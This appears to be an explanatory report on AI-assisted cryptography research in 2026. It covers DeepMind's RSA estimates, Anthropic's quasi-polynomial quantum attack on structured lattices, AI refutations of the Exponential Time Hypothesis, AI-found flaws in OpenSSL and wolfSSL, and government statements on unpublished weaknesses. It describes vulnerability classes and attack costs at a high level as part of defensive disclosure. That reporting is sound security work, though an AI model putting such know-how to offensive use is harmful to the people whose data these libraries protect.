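A 3.5-fold saving and a 1,600-fold saving differ in kind as well as size. Better engineering runs the same operations faster, for instance by moving them to GPUs or keeping more processors busy. A constant-factor gain cuts the number of operations by the same proportion at every key size. A better test for discarding useless relations might do this. Neither lets an attacker factor much larger numbers, because the work grows so steeply with the size of the number. If a factoring program for 1024-bit numbers became 3.5 times faster, it could factor numbers only about 50 bits longer on the same budget.

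A new algorithm can change how quickly the work grows with key size. The 2007 forgery method lowered the constant in the sieve formula from 1.923 to 1.526 for attackers with access to a signer, so its advantage over factoring increases with longer keys. The researchers estimate that it reduces the work by a factor of 2^15 at 1,024 bits and 2^22 at 2,048 bits, where the conventional security level is 2^112. An algorithm whose running time grew only as a modest power of the number of digits would slow that growth far more, and could make even much longer RSA keys unsafe.

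A figure for a single key size isn't enough to tell which kind of gain a researcher has made. DeepMind's factors of 1,600 and 30 come from changes to the method, not just better engineering, but both are estimates for 1024-bit keys. To judge what they mean for 2048-bit keys, cryptographers need the corresponding formula or estimates at several key sizes. Preferably, they would also have a test on smaller numbers to check that the savings appear in practice.

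## Theorems about lattice cryptography and what they mean for real key sizes

DeepMind estimated its savings on RSA for a single key size, whereas on November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a formula for how the resources needed for an attack on certain lattice problems grow with size. The result helps attackers only at sizes far beyond any key in use. It appeared in one of four papers whose results were found by an internal research version of Claude. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three support the security of lattice schemes. The proof checker Lean has verified the proofs. According to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on December 5, the papers are unrelated to the unpublished weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government.

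### What the papers prove

ML-KEM's security depends on the hardness of Module-LWE, a structured version of learning with errors. The equations still have the form b = a·s + e, but the entries are polynomials with n coefficients each, multiplied using the rule x^n = −1, as in HAWK. The number of polynomials in the secret is the rank, k. When k is 1, the problem is called Ring-LWE. The smallest version of ML-KEM has n = 256 and k = 2, which gives 512 secret coefficients.

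The structure saves a lot of space and time. An unstructured scheme with 512 secret numbers would need a table of 512 × 512 = 262,144 random numbers for its equations. ML-KEM needs four polynomials, with 1,024 coefficients in total. A program can work out the rest of the table from these, because multiplying a polynomial by x only moves its coefficients along one place and flips the sign of the one that wraps around.

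An attacker might be able to use this regularity too. The most practical attacks essentially ignore it, according to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Cryptographers have assumed that structured lattices are as hard to break as generic ones, but Anthropic's main theorem contradicts this assumption for quantum computers when n is extremely large.

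The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, gives the running time in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Leaving out less important factors, the algorithm takes

n^(p(k) · log n)

steps, where n is a power of two and p(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is n^O(log n), which theorists call quasi-polynomial. It eventually grows faster than any polynomial, such as n^10, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. The theorem covers some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, not all of them. Ryan notes that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank strongly affect whether such an attack succeeds.

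Earlier quantum algorithms had come close to solving LWE. Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, solved a quantum problem to which LWE can be converted. But their algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of quantum samples, and the conversion supplies only a polynomial number, so the algorithm does not solve LWE.

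The three supporting papers concern unstructured lattices. No one can currently prove outright that LWE is hard, because that would also prove that one-way functions exist, which is an open problem. Theorists usually prove a weaker result, such as that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a lattice problem that has resisted attack for decades. CIRG considers the new results meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured schemes will withstand quantum computers.

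Anthropic also told the group that it had found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. A failed search is weaker evidence than a theorem, and its value depends on the effort behind it. CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks, and how much effort went into each.

### How a fast-sounding attack can cost more than 2^1000 operations

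The expression n^O(log n) describes growth and leaves out a constant. Call the constant c and use logarithms to base 2. Since n is the same as 2^(log n), the running time becomes

n^(c · log n) = 2^(c · (log n)²).

For n = 256, log n is 8 and its square is 64, so the attack takes 2^(64c) operations. The theorem doesn't specify c, which could be 1 or 100. If c is 1, the imaginary machine from the first section could finish the 2^64 operations in 18 seconds. If c is 2, the attack takes 2^128 operations, as many as trying every AES-128 key.

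CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would actually need. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If the constant c absorbs all the factors that the formula leaves out, it must therefore be more than 1000/64, or about 15.6. The imaginary machine would need about 3 × 10^275 years to perform 2^1000 operations. *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes the attack's running time only as longer than the life of the galaxy. Quantum operations also take far more resources than ordinary ones, and no existing quantum computer could run the attack.

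The next table shows why the theorem is still important. It sets c to 16, the smallest whole number that fits CIRG's estimate, and compares the new attack with a hypothetical exponential attack that takes 2^(n/2) operations. At n = 256, the hypothetical attack takes 2^128 operations, roughly the security level ML-KEM's designers intended for its smallest version.

| n | Exponential attack, 2^(n/2) | Quasi-polynomial attack, 2^(16 (log n)²) |
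|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^4,096 |

The quasi-polynomial attack is much slower than the other at n = 256 and becomes faster between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192. At that size both take more than 2^2,000 operations, so nobody could ever run either. The real constant is larger, so the crossover would come at an even larger n. Computer scientists call such algorithms galactic because they are faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large to matter in practice.

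A theorist would look at the bottom row, where the exponent falls by a factor of eight. That gap widens without limit as n grows, so the algebraic structure gives a quantum attacker a real advantage, and someone may find a more efficient way to use it. To bring the work at n = 256 down to 2^128, later researchers would have to cut c from at least 16 to 2. By comparison, a year of progress on seven-round ChaCha cut the exponent of the best attack by about a fifth. A cut of seven-eighths would probably need another new idea, but language models have been producing new ideas quickly this year, and CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect a better attack in the near future. The group considers the key question to be whether that attack will reduce the work needed to break the standards.

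Lean can't help much with that question, because it has confirmed only that the algorithm works and that its running time grows as stated. People and AI models estimated the figure of 2^1000, which applies to the current algorithm and not to any successor.

### Larger polynomials or more of them

Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes the algorithm as a theoretically faster way to crack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The speed-up appears as n increases, so this description is true only if the schemes grow that way. Both standards instead keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more polynomials, which is why the three versions of ML-KEM have ranks of 2, 3 and 4.

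With n fixed at 256, the running time is 2^(64 · p(k)), up to the constant. Suppose that p(k) grows in proportion to k, which is the best case for the attacker unless it doesn't grow at all. The exponent is then proportional to the total number of secret coefficients, 256k, so the attack is exponential again. If the running time is 2^1,024 for the smallest version, it is 2^1,536 and 2^2,048 for the next two. A steeper polynomial would make the larger versions even harder to attack. This supports CIRG's advice to use the highest security level that an application can handle.

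The amount of computation an attack needs, rather than the choice of rank over degree, protects the standards at their present sizes. If somebody reduced c to 2 or less at n = 256, the steep rise in computation with k would do little to protect users of the smallest version.

FN-DSA, the signature standard that NIST is developing from Falcon, has a larger version that increases n from 512 to 1,024 instead of increasing the rank. Ryan lists it among the schemes whose security analysis the new results could affect, but CIRG's estimate covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If the formula applies with c = 16, attacking the two versions would take 2^1,296 and 2^1,600 operations. Both numbers are enormous, but doubling n raises the exponent by less than a quarter, whereas it would double the exponent of the invented exponential attack. Designers who increased n to restore a lost security margin would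 therefore gain much less than they used to expect.

### How cryptographers, NIST and Anthropic read the result

NIST (2026) responded on December 3 with a short statement saying that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. The table lists this assessment with the other main ones, including Anthropic's as Otto reports it.

| Source | Keys in use now | Longer term | Advice |
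|---|---|---|---|
| CIRG, November 30 | The new attack costs vastly more than older ones | The attack will probably improve, with unknown effect on the standards | Continue the transition, and standardise more kinds of scheme |
| Anthropic, November 30 (Otto) | No real-world risk | Somewhat less confidence in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Not given |
| Ryan, December 1 | No practical attack | Key strengths need reassessing | Keep existing keys and wait for guidance |
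| NIST, December 3 | Confident in the standards | Existing projections need urgent re-evaluation | Speed up the transition aggressively |

Nobody in the table thinks that current keys are in danger, but they disagree more about the future. According to Otto, Anthropic tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat, and although the company is less sure of structured lattices than before, it still ranks the two standards among "the strongest public key algorithms available". CIRG is more cautious about the future, and its caution seems better founded, because Anthropic's tests can show that its own method is hopeless at n = 256 but can't rule out a different method that exploits the same structure.

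Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, expected on December 1 that it would take weeks or months to work out what the results mean for the standards. NIST declared its confidence two days later, but it had a head start because Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers on November 16. Seventeen days is enough to check that an attack is galactic, which only requires an estimate of the computation it needs, but it is very little time to find out how far the attack can be improved. NIST's statement is therefore best read as covering only the published version.

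The advice also depends on what a system uses today. Ryan tells those who already run lattice schemes to do nothing, since a rushed change of keys or algorithms is more likely to expose data than the new attack is. He recommends that those still planning to adopt them watch for guidance. CIRG doesn't want them to wait, because the older public-key systems they would keep using can be broken with far fewer quantum resources than the new attack requires. That argument is hard to rebut, since RSA would still be easier for a quantum computer to break even if the new attack's exponent were a hundred times closer to practical.

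CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and systems that can replace a single scheme quickly. It urges NIST to standardise more varied designs even if they are slower. NIST has already picked HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026), who has worked in the field for nearly three decades, similarly sees no immediate threat but warns against dismissing the result.

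### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month before the lattice papers, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the main conjectures about how hard computing problems are. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the hypothesis, which held that the worst cases of 3-SAT always take exponential time. In 3-SAT, a program has to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. Faster methods had lowered this to about 2^(0.39n), but the exponent was still proportional to n.

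OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, along with a manuscript and a Lean formalisation, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic published its own the next day, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model discovered that algorithm, which also counts the solutions, and Anthropic formalised the result in Lean. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n, as n/log n does. The algorithm is still much slower than a polynomial-time one, so the refutation doesn't show that P equals NP.

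Theorists had used the hypothesis to prove lower bounds on the time needed to solve various problems, including some lattice problems. Those proofs assume the hypothesis is true, so they no longer establish those bounds.

The refutation has also led to new attacks. In a footnote, CIRG mentions recent classical attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's result and run in slightly subexponential time. They are separate from Anthropic's quantum algorithm, and the group gives no exact running times or costs for them. In general, an attacker can rewrite a key search as a satisfiability problem in which the unknown bits are the variables and the conditions come from the public key. A faster satisfiability algorithm then speeds up the search, if the rewriting doesn't add too many variables. Structured lattices may be more exposed because multiplying two polynomials takes roughly n log n steps,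 compared with n² for an unstructured table, and fewer steps mean fewer extra variables.

In practice, OpenAI's algorithm offers no speed-up. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does better than exhaustive search. The version in the main text needs at least 2^(10^10) variables. A better version in an appendix still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input that large. An attack that used either version unchanged on an ML-KEM key would therefore amount to trying every key, with added overhead. Szeider also checked the statement that Lean had verified and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker but still subexponential bound.

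There is also a subexponential result for unstructured lattices. In September, before either refutation, Hu (2026) proved in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n + o(n) Samples* that a classical computer can tell LWE samples from random numbers in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) for two ranges of parameters. The attacker needs only slightly more than n samples. Hu states that the analysis assumes equations without the module structure, so it doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM.

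The double logarithm grows so slowly that the gain is hard to see at any realistic size. ln ln n is about 1.83 at n = 512 and about 2.63 at n = 1,048,576. Between those two sizes, the exponent in Hu's formula grows about 1,426-fold, compared with 2,048-fold for an ordinary exponential attack.

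## Flaws found in cryptographic software and protocols

Nobody can run the new lattice attacks against keys of a realistic size. Programming mistakes in software that handles keys are a more immediate danger, because an attacker can often exploit them with an ordinary computer. Since August 2025, AI systems have found dozens of such mistakes in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs call to encrypt data and check identities.

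### OpenSSL

OpenSSL, the best-known of these libraries, encrypts at least two-thirds of internet traffic, according to industry estimates in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. Experts have reviewed its code for more than two decades. In August 2025, the security company AISLE ran its AI system on that code and found three previously unknown flaws in about a week. According to company figures quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026), AISLE found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received 2025 numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Ten of the 13 became public only in January 2026.

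The next table covers the four main releases from January to August 2026. The figures come from OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the project's own list for one version of the library, and from Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*. The sixth column counts flaws that, according to OpenSSL's descriptions, could let an attacker forge data, read protected data or gain use of a key. It excludes memory errors, which can indirectly have the same result.

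| Release | Flaws | High | Moderate | Low | Weaken encryption or authentication | Credit AISLE, Anthropic or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| April | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| June | 17 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| August | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 45 | 2 | 10 | 33 | 11 | 29 |

The last column is only a rough count of what AI found, because most credits name a person and an employer but no tool. AISLE says its system found the January flaws autonomously, and OpenSSL credits Claude by name for the June flaw rated High. OpenSSL credits Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, sometimes with others, for all seven June flaws in the sixth column. Gaynor co-wrote Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, so he may well have used that model, but OpenSSL doesn't say whether he did. Other researchers may have used AI without mentioning it.

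Some of the January flaws had been in the code since 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. Twelve of the 45 affect version 1.0.2, released in 2015, and all twelve crash a program, corrupt its memory or make it use too much memory. But ten of the eleven flaws in the sixth column affect only version 3.0, released in 2021, or later versions. Perhaps reviewers had already found most of the cryptographic mistakes in the older code and had spent less time on the newer parts.

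OpenSSL has continued to publish fixes at a high rate. *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) counts roughly a dozen fixes in each library in September. OpenSSL announced three more flaws on November 17, according to CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026), and four on November 24.

### wolfSSL and the search with Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searches for flaws. The model gets a program and its source code in an isolated environment, with a short request to find a security vulnerability. Many copies work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain serious bugs. Each copy reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions and writes a report. Another copy then judges whether the bug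 is real and important.

This search found weaknesses in several popular cryptographic libraries. In wolfSSL, a library of about two million lines, the first findings led to eight CVE records and a new release. wolfSSL's developers say they were already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Claude Opus and other models, none of which had found these flaws. That is good evidence that Mythos Preview added something, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the developers don't say how much computing Anthropic used or whether the other models ran in a similar system.

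By November 2, Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard listed 13 public CVE records for wolfSSL, two of them for the same finding, and one each for OpenSSL, Botan, NSS, libgcrypt and libssh2. The libgcrypt flaw was a memory error in code for ML-DSA, so software for the new post-quantum standards can have ordinary bugs.

### Kinds of mistake

The table sorts the 45 OpenSSL flaws and the 12 wolfSSL findings by the mistake that caused them.

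| Mistake | OpenSSL | wolfSSL | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, crashes and excessive memory use | 34 | 5 | A crash, or occasionally control of the program |
| Certificates, signatures, tags or keys handled wrongly | 6 | 6 | Forged messages or identities, and sometimes exposed keys |
| Data left unprotected or memory disclosed | 3 | 0 | Someone can read or change part of the data |
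| A value that must never repeat is reused | 1 | 1 | Loss of confidentiality, and sometimes forgery |
| Error messages that reveal secrets | 1 | 0 | Use of the victim's private key |

Memory errors happen when a program reads or writes outside the space it has reserved, or uses memory it has already released. They also occur in video players and web browsers. Most of those in OpenSSL can only crash a program, but a few might let an attacker run code on the victim's machine and possibly read keys and messages directly. Both OpenSSL flaws rated High in the first table are memory errors. A third High-rated flaw, from September, can cause a program to send pieces of its memory over the network unencrypted, according to The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026).

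The mistakes in the second row are more specific to cryptography. With authenticated encryption, the recipient's software should reject any message whose tag is wrong. wolfSSL and OpenSSL both had functions that could report success without checking the tag properly. The mistake in wolfSSL affected ChaCha20-Poly1305, a common combination of the ChaCha cipher with a tag, and the one in OpenSSL affected several ciphers when the message was empty. Ordinary tests can easily miss such mistakes because valid messages still decrypt correctly.

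A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website or person, and software has to check the signature before trusting the key. wolfSSL accepted signatures on message fingerprints that were shorter than the rules allow. The flaw affects versions from 3.12.0 until the fix in 5.9.1, according to MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Anthropic's title for the finding refers to certificate forgery "for arbitrary hosts", but the official description is more cautious. It describes the effect as reduced security, and only when certain other signature types are also enabled.

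Neither list includes a faulty random number generator. The closest flaws concern nonces, values that must be different for every message. One OpenSSL function ignored the nonce supplied by the calling program, so every message encrypted under a given key used the same nonce. wolfSSL repeated nonces when it used the ARIA cipher. WEP, the old Wi-Fi standard, failed for much the same reason.

Timing leaks are also rare. One of the three flaws AISLE found in August 2025 was a timing leak in OpenSSL's code for SM2, a Chinese public-key standard, on some ARM processors. A related flaw from June 2026 leaked information through error codes instead. With enough attempts, an attacker could use the victim's RSA key to decrypt or sign messages. Cryptographers have known about this kind of attack since 1998, but OpenSSL rated the flaw Low severity because it knew of no application that exposed it to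 remote attackers.

Of the eleven OpenSSL flaws outside the first row, five weaken only authentication and one can only disclose data. The other five either threaten both authentication and confidentiality or expose a private key. All 57 flaws in the table let an attacker get around the cipher, usually because the program skips a check or protects less data than it should. None provides a faster way to solve the mathematical problem behind a cipher.

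Finding such mistakes also seems to be much cheaper than cryptanalysis. Carlini and colleagues ran their search a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for under $20,000 and got several dozen findings, at hundreds of dollars each. The HAWK attack alone cost about $100,000. The comparison is rough because OpenBSD isn't a cryptographic library, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the easiest way past strong encryption is usually to exploit such mistakes rather than break the encryption itself.

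Judging by the OpenSSL project's descriptions, none of the eleven OpenSSL flaws undermines an ordinary encrypted web connection. They mostly affect rarely used functions, certificate management or an older format for encrypted messages. Eight are rated Low and three Moderate. Only three of the 45 flaws affect OpenSSL's FIPS module, the core that the US government certifies.

On Anthropic's dashboard, by contrast, the cryptographic mistakes in wolfSSL have higher ratings than the memory errors. Of the cryptographic mistakes, one is rated critical, five high and one medium. Some of them are in more central functions, but the ratings also come from different assessors. For example, the OpenSSL flaw credited to Claude is rated critical on the dashboard, while OpenSSL rates it High. Security firms working for Anthropic gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, but a library's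 own developers may know better how many programs use the faulty function.

### Protocols

Flaws can also be in the protocol that the software runs, which is the series of messages that two parties exchange to agree on keys and prove who they are. Researchers look for these flaws with Tamarin and ProVerif, two programs that analyse a formal model of the protocol. The model describes each message and what the attacker can do, and usually assumes that the ciphers are perfect. The program looks for a sequence of messages that reveals a secret or lets the attacker impersonate someone. Such analysis can reveal flaws of the general kind that Naskrecki's agents found in a voting protocol.

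Writing these protocol models takes specialist knowledge, so it is a natural task for a language model. But Tamarin's result applies only to the protocol model as written, a limitation similar to that of the Lean proof for the AES attack. If a language model leaves out a message or gives the attacker too little power, Tamarin may produce a valid proof that doesn't show the real protocol is secure. A test of this ability should therefore count how many models match the protocol, not only how many Tamarin accepts.

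A formal model of a protocol can also miss mistakes in the code. One of the June flaws in OpenSSL concerns a protocol for managing certificates. When an authority replaces its main key, the specification requires the client to check that the old key has signed the new one, but a typo made OpenSSL use the wrong certificate for the check. A formal model based on the specification would have included the correct check, so analyzing it would not have revealed the flaw.

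In March, the OpenSSL developer Viktor Dukhovni found another mistake, in how a server chooses a key exchange method. With a certain setting, the server could choose an older method even though both sides supported a post-quantum one. An eavesdropper who recorded that connection could decrypt it with a future quantum computer without breaking ML-KEM.

### False reports and the work of fixing

Maintainers spend time on every report, even if it is wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer project curl, ended its rewards for security reports early in 2026. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* attributes this to a flood of poor AI-generated submissions. In the same article, OpenSSL's technical head praises the quality of AISLE's reports, so using AI doesn't by itself make a report bad.

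The quality of reports to curl has since improved. According to clawdbytes (2026), a second-hand account, the project reopened its reporting channel in March and then received reports at twice the 2025 rate. Roughly 15% described real vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the flood, so maintainers still have to read six or seven reports to find one vulnerability. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes an industry working group that is preparing guidance to help projects spot and handle AI-assisted submissions.

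Anthropic reports a far higher success rate, but it measures something else. These are its totals for all open-source software, not just cryptographic libraries, on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
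| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms have reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic prioritizes those it considers most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. If 5.8% of those were wrong, the same rate as among the reviewed findings, maintainers would have received nearly 190 false reports, though the true number could be higher or lower.

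False reports are probably harder to avoid for the cryptographic mistakes than for memory errors. An automatic tool can detect a memory error while the program runs, and Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 bugs an earlier Claude model reported in the Firefox browser were real. No such tool can detect that a program has accepted a bad certificate, because that requires knowing what the program should have done. The near-perfect results for memory errors therefore may not extend to cryptographic mistakes.

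Even a correct report may add nothing new. More than one party reported four of the nine OpenSSL flaws in the August advisory. VulnCheck, a security company that examined Anthropic's public ledger, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Such overlaps waste effort, and they suggest that attackers with similar tools could find the same flaws. This risk makes slow patching more worrying, and only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic has reported have a patch.

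Maintainers can only work so fast, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Fixes can also be wrong. An incomplete September fix caused one of the four OpenSSL flaws announced on November 24, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件 QUICなどでサービス停止のおそれ、修正版は12月1日* (2026).

AI can also write some of the fixes. AISLE says it found 20 OpenSSL flaws between August 2025 and April 2026, and that OpenSSL accepted patches its system generated for ten of them. OpenSSL's developers still had to review each patch before releasing it.

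## Official statements about weaknesses that remain unpublished

Anyone can look up the faulty code in OpenSSL or wolfSSL. In the first week of December 2026, US and British officials and two AI companies confirmed that AI research had also found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography now in use, but they released no details. Outsiders can judge the discoveries only by what the officials and companies said and did.

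### December 2 to December 6

On Wednesday, December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office announced in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

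The NSA separately told operators of the government's classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also told them to find and remove several methods it doesn't approve, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies widely use. The NSA didn't say that anyone had broken or weakened these methods. For systems that can't switch yet, it suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the agency didn't say whether the discoveries went beyond published work. Many readers therefore connected the warning with Anthropic's lattice papers, which had appeared two days earlier.

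That night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The two-sentence statement doesn't mention any discovery. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was blunter on social media, saying that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal" (quoted in Ma, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, 2026).

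On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cleared up the confusion about the lattice papers by telling journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, which are in use now. He said that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

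The Financial Times reported the same day that the discoveries came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two companies confirmed this on Saturday, December 5. In a joint statement, they wrote that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of a coordinated effort with the government to calm the public after a week of mixed messages.

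VandeHei (2026) gives the latest account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, from Sunday, December 6. He reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. He writes that the companies haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He names no source for this claim, and it is a forecast of what the companies might do, so it deserves less weight than the signed statements.

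### What is known and what is missing

The statements establish that Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies and governments have withheld which algorithms are affected, the methods, the resources an attack would require and the dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that nobody has said whether the findings only weaken the affected standards or defeat them completely.

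It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same result. If they did so independently, that is good evidence that the result is correct and that others could reach it too. But "separately found weaknesses" could equally describe two unrelated results. The US agencies spoke of "discoveries" and Whitehouse of "a discovery", so their wording doesn't settle the question.

Two well-known specialists have suggested that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which secure many web connections, may have such a weakness. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred this from the NSA's list of methods to replace, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). According to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source, whom he didn't name, had told him that one such curve was "broken", and he noted that cryptographers use the word differently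 from other people. Neither statement confirms a weakness. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) cautions that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so a method's absence from its approved list doesn't by itself mean it is insecure.

The official reassurances are not identical, and the speakers are working to different deadlines:

| Speaker | Assessment of the threat | Deadline for switching |
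|---|---|---|
| US agencies, December 2 | Not "immediate and widespread" | Accelerate at once, for classified and military networks |
| NCSC, December 3 | "No immediate threat" | End of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, unchanged |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | First half of 2027, for their own systems |

The American wording is the weakest. As Valsorda points out, a threat could be immediate without being widespread if only a few organisations could afford the attack. The companies' wording also does not rule out a threat to governments.

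In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explains why the NSA is telling people to hurry when the threat isn't immediate. The agency has secrets that it wants to keep for 75 years or more, which is longer than most people need to protect data such as their shopping history. It therefore has to worry about recorded messages even if a practical attack is decades away.

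How urgently anyone should respond depends on how much computation the attack needs, which outsiders can't measure. Suppose a scheme's designers claim 128 bits of security. Cryptographers would consider it broken by an attack of either 2^110 or 2^80 operations. The imaginary machine from the first section would need about 41 million years for the 2^110 attack and two weeks for the 2^80 attack. Officials could truthfully say of either that it was no immediate threat to the public. But an intelligence service might find a way to run the 2^80 attack, whereas the 2^110 attack would matter mainly because later researchers could improve it.

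### How good the testimony is

The people vouching for the discoveries are well placed to judge them. The NSA has long experience of breaking and protecting codes, and raising an alarm over a faulty proof would embarrass it. Whitehouse's confirmation adds less than a second opinion normally would, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Still, the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which has the expertise to check such a result, and Whitehouse called it valid when he could have referred all questions to the Americans.

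The statements from most of the eight technology companies add little. The companies endorsed a switch that many of them were already making, and Google had recommended in March that organisations complete it by 2029. Only Prince, speaking for Cloudflare, said publicly that he had been briefed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have more at stake. They had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years but now promise to finish by the middle of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Most official deadlines are years later. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2035 overall, and until 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Moving this quickly takes engineers away from other work. Outsiders can check part of the progress, because anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which key exchange those servers use.

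The companies would have had to switch eventually, though, so the only added cost is that of switching early. They also sell AI models, and news that these models can find flaws in internet encryption is good advertising. The NSA has a motive too, since it has been preparing people for this transition since 2015 and the discoveries strengthen its case. None of this makes a false claim likely. The companies and two governments would all have to maintain it, and the companies would later have to explain why they had nothing to publish.

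The reassurance that the threat isn't immediate has less support. Everyone who gave it wanted to prevent panic, and cryptocurrency prices had already plunged. The best evidence for it is that the NCSC has kept its 2030 deadline. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, called for urgent action, but the NCSC asked organisations only to keep to its existing timelines. If British officials expected ordinary systems to be broken soon, they would probably have brought the deadline forward.

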